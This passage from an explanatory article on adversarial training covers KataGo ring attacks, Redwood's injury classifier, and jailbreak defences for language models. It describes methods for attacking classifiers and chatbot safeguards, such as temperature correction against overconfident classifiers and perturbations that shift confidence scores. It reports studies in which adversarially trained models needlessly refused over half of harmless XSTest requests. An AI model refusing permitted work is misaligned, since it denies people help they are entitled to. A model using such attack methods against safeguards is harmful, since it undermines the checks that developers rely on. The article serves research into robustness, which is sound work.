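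Some results suggest progress. Tseng and colleagues trained one more attacker against the final network, starting from an early version of the old attacker that had not yet learned to exploit rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where it stopped improving. The old attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues had also found that adversarial training raised the amount of computing an attacker needed for a given win rate, and they thought it plausible that much more training would make attacks require too much computing to be practical.

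The results of KataGo's own adversarial training are less encouraging. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the old attacker used 10% as much compute as the 2022 network's training and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Almost a year and a half after adversarial training began, a new attacker needed 9% of KataGo's training compute to win 75%. The attack had become less reliable and took about two thirds more compute in absolute terms, but this was still a small fraction of what KataGo's training used. Adding more hand-built positions of the same sort would probably continue this slow improvement, but a training method that learned the general rule from a few examples could stop the attack much sooner.

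### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly made Go programs stronger without testing them against newly trained attackers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, raising the win rate against four KataGo models from 53.6% to 60.9% on the full board. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

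KataGo's *Releases* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that addresses blind spots during analysis. If a user plays deeper into a variation and the search finds a good move it had missed, KataGo remembers the move and is far more likely to find it when the user steps back to an earlier position. The feature, which was off by default, helps only after the search has found the move.

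KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026 and released transformer networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This improvement may also help against rings, but the announcement doesn't mention them, and the 2024 experiment is a reason for caution about relying on a change of design.

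People can also beat KataGo without a trained attack if they have a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (Now Finance, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). In the deciding game Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. That game was mainly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting in the middle, so it provides little evidence about the ring weakness. Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

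## Language models and their confidence scores

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Like an opponent in Go, someone attacking a language model usually isn't limited by a perturbation budget and can enter anything the system accepts. The attacker may want a text classifier to give the wrong label, or a chatbot to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse.

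### Why text is harder to train on

An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens in text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the inner maximisation of adversarial training a hard combinatorial problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt, and training would need a new search for every example.

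No norm measures whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. Researchers therefore limit a rough proxy for the change in meaning, or have people check that the right answer hasn't changed.

Adversarial training also has a different aim for chatbots. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an image classifier should give the same label when an image changes slightly, whereas a chatbot should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. An attacking prompt therefore doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt.

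### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project that relied on people to write the attacks. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a text classifier that would almost never miss a dangerous case, using injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for real danger. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and the classifier had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character.

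The filter accepted a sentence only if the classifier's estimated probability of an injury was below about 0.2%. To set this threshold, the team had people compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and chose the strictest setting at which people still preferred the filtered ones at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, similar to the share of unaltered photographs that the MIT network rejected at a 99% threshold. But rejections did little harm here, because the story generator could propose another sentence.

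The team then attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand, which added 1,492 to the training data.
- GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the handwritten examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

Other people labelled the results and found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. Many attempted attacks had therefore not fooled the classifier, because the text contained no clear injury.

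After the three rounds, contractors needed about twice as long to find an adversarial example:

| Classifier | Average time with the tool | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training barely changed the classifier's performance on ordinary text. Among 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these before the training and two after. It rejected 25.5% of harmless excerpts before and 24.5% after. Because it missed only two excerpts with injuries before the training, the test could hardly have detected an improvement in that number.

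Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to rule out failures, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in under half an hour. This was despite a strict threshold, which meant that the classifier had to be about 99.8% confident in its wrong answer. The contractors' later examples were mostly borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found examples with direct injuries. The classifier may have learned to recognise the contractors' usual tactics more than injuries in general.

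### Attacking the model's internal representations

Computers can write attacks too, but this is expensive. *MixAT* (2025) cites an earlier method that kept generating new attack text during training and needed more than 100 hours of processor time for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper puts that method's cost at about $192, compared with $20 for a method that perturbs the model's input vectors and $8 for one that perturbs its hidden layers.

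These lower-compute methods work because a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. An attack can change those numbers by small amounts, so projected gradient descent works again. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations in the same way. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the algorithm as finding a limited change δ to the internal representation f(x) that raises the loss as much as possible, then training the model to give the correct output from f(x) + δ.

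For a chatbot, the training loss typically has three parts:

loss = log p(harmful reply | attacked prompt) − log p(refusal | attacked prompt) − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt)

Lowering this loss makes harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely under attack. The last term is meant to keep the model useful on ordinary prompts.

The main weakness is that most altered embeddings do not correspond to any text, so the model may learn to resist attacks that nobody could type and remain vulnerable to typed ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that latent training usually simulates too few kinds of harmful reply, and proposes a version that covers more. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the computation needed by not updating all of the model's parameters, but so far only for language models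 used as classifiers.

### Robustness and needless refusals

*MixAT* combines the two approaches by rewording a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. The table compares this with each approach on its own. An attack on a request counts as successful if any of several methods produced a harmful reply. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to reveal needless refusals.

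| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no adversarial training | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, embeddings only | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten requests only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, combined | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no adversarial training | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.7% |
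| Qwen2.5 14B, embeddings only | 92.5% | 52.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewritten requests only | 85.0% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, combined | 15.0% | 40.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, no adversarial training | 100.0% | 98.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, embeddings only | 82.5% | 42.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, rewritten requests only | 100.0% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, combined | 7.5% | 47.2% | 80.7% |

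The combined method is much more robust than either part alone, but the three models it produced refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Their scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the problem. XSTest probably overstates how often the models would refuse harmless requests in everyday use, since its requests are meant to look suspicious. The same models answered 85% to 90% of 40 simpler harmless questions.

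The robustness gains also shrank when a stronger attack appeared. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a version of the combined method against an attack that uses a language model to write natural-sounding requests. The attack succeeded on 77% of harmful requests with Llama 3 8B and 75% with Qwen2.5 14B. None of the other attacks they tested succeeded on more than 5%. *MixAT* had reported overall attack success of 15% and 5% for this version. The two studies used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

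Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training request but covered too few kinds of request. They therefore generated 1,000 new prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training data, kept the 16 most effective, and perturbed the embeddings of those. This reduced overall attack success to 36% on Llama 3 8B and 18% on Qwen2.5 14B. Both parts were necessary, since training Llama on the generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings left overall attack success at 88%.

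Much of this improvement is against an attack that the models had, in effect, trained on, because the strongest test attack generated its prompts in the same way as the training method. On Llama, that attack's success rate fell from 88% with embedding training alone to 32%, while the success rate of attacks using optimised strings of tokens rose from 4% to 8%. It is not yet known how well the new models resist a different kind of natural-sounding request. The results also don't show robustness within a fixed budget, because Hu and colleagues limited the number of steps in the training attack but not the size of the change to the embeddings.

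The new method also made the models less helpful. The share of XSTest requests they answered fell from 66% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. These starting figures are much lower than those in *MixAT*, so the two studies probably scored the test differently. With gentler settings, Llama answered almost as many requests as before, but it was only about as robust as with earlier methods.

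Refusing more requests does not by itself make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

Better training data may therefore reduce needless refusals without losing robustness. *AdvChain* (2025) trains reasoning models on examples in which the model hesitates and then corrects itself. These models refused fewer harmless requests than conventionally trained ones, and their scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by at most two points. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent training can severely reduce a model's usefulness and requires more than 150,000 examples. It also reports that training on statements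 about personality traits instead of harmful behaviour gives similar robustness with a thousandth as many examples.

### Whether larger models are more robust

The largest model in the *MixAT* comparison was also the most robust after combined training, but the evidence for an effect of size is weak. Each percentage in the attack column comes from only 40 requests, so the difference between 15% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model is three requests. Needless refusals show no clear trend with size, since the larger Qwen model answered more harmless requests than the smaller one after combined training but fewer after embedding training.

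*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models over a much wider range, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks. Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. When models judged film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

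With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly attack and defence improve with more computation. Suppose that doubling the computation used for adversarial training means an attacker needs 1.4 times as much as before to keep the same success rate. If both sides double their computation, the attacker's success rate rises. They found that attackers had this advantage at every model size they studied, although it shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, defenders could eventually gain the advantage with large enough models, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

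### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

Some text classifiers appear robust only because their confidence scores give an attacker nothing to work with. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, by Vyas Raina, Samson Tan and colleagues, demonstrates this using temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p꜀ = e^(l꜀/T) / Σᵢ e^(lᵢ/T)

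Here l꜀ is the logit of class c. As with any rescaling of the logits, the classifier's confidence changes but its answers do not.

Suppose the correct class in a two-class classifier leads by 2 logits. An attacker tries replacing a word, and the lead falls to 1.5. The table shows the confidence the attacker would see before and after the change.

| Temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 81.8% |
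| 0.05 | over 99.9999999% | over 99.9999999% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.4% |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker can see that the change helped and build on it. At the other two temperatures, this signal almost disappears, although the classifier is just as close to making a mistake. This is a text version of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found in image defences.

Raina and colleagues tested the effect on classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive. The table gives accuracy under one attack that substitutes words.

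| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, after correcting the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 20.4% | – |
| The same classifier at a very low temperature | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Latorre and colleagues' method | 87.9% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD training on embeddings | 88.2% | 26.7% | – |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

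The second row shows that the apparent robustness can be entirely false, since its classifier gives exactly the same answers as the first row's. The third row uses the method Latorre and colleagues had proposed for finding better update directions. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence to a step in that method that normalises gradients during training. Adding this step to PGD training produced the same illusion of robustness.

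An attacker corrects the temperature by collecting some ordinary labelled reviews and finding the T that minimises the average cross-entropy on them. For an overconfident classifier, this T is above 1, which brings its confidence into a normal range. The attacker then builds adversarial examples against the rescaled copy and uses them on the original classifier. They also work on the original because both versions assign the same label to any given input.

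This correction didn't work on a classifier made artificially underconfident, which kept 27.6% accuracy under the same attack. Searching directly for the temperature that made attacks most successful reduced its accuracy to 20.9%, close to the original classifier's 20.4%.

A confidence threshold would add little protection for these overconfident classifiers. With Latorre and colleagues' method, confidence averaged 99.97% on ordinary reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones, so a 99% threshold would accept nearly all reviews of both kinds.

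Training at a high temperature can give a network some real robustness. It pulls the class probabilities closer together, so the network has to push its logits further apart to reduce the loss. Training at T = 200 raised accuracy under the same attack from 21.4% to 31.5%, measured after correcting the temperature, but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Raina and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to models that generate text.

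### Changing the confidence without changing the answer

An attacker can also target the confidence score. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, published in August 2026, tested this on four models that answer questions about images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 but had to leave every word of the answer the same. It lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones.

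The study covered seven confidence measures, including the probability of the answer's tokens and small classifiers, called probes, applied to the model's internal activations. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 on unaltered images. The attack reduced it to 0.09 or less in every combination. At that level, the model was nearly always more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one.

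This attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker who had to guess which were correct from the model's original confidence did less damage, but still reduced the AUROC of two probes to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than chance.

The attack was less reliable when the models gave longer answers, many of which included explanations. Probes on two of the four models stayed above chance there, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62. The researchers could not explain why the attack worked less well on these two models than on the others.

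Asking a second, independent model to judge the answer helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. The second model's average AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images altered to attack the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker could use its gradients.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, using a loss similar to that of TRADES to train new probes for each of the twelve combinations. One term rewarded the probe for separating right answers from wrong ones, and another, with weight β, penalised the largest change that an attack could cause in the probe's output. They decided in advance to count a probe as successful only if it had an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and did better on unaltered images than a guess based on the answer's wording alone.

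No probe met both conditions in any of the twelve settings. Raising β made the probes more stable but less informative. In one setting, AUROC under attack rose from 0.06 to 0.39, while AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The best result under attack in any setting was 0.536.

Limited computing power may explain some of these failures. In eleven settings, the training attack took five steps instead of ten, and the researchers updated the altered images half as often. They acknowledge that stronger training might have produced more robust probes. But the one setting with the full training attack also failed, with an AUROC of only 0.517.

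A more important limit is that the researchers trained only the probes and kept the vision-language models fixed. A probe cannot change the activations it reads, so it can become stable only by ignoring the features that the attack alters. Those features also help tell right answers from wrong ones. Adversarially training an image classifier changes the features themselves. The researchers did not try this with the vision-language models, so a robust confidence score may still be possible.
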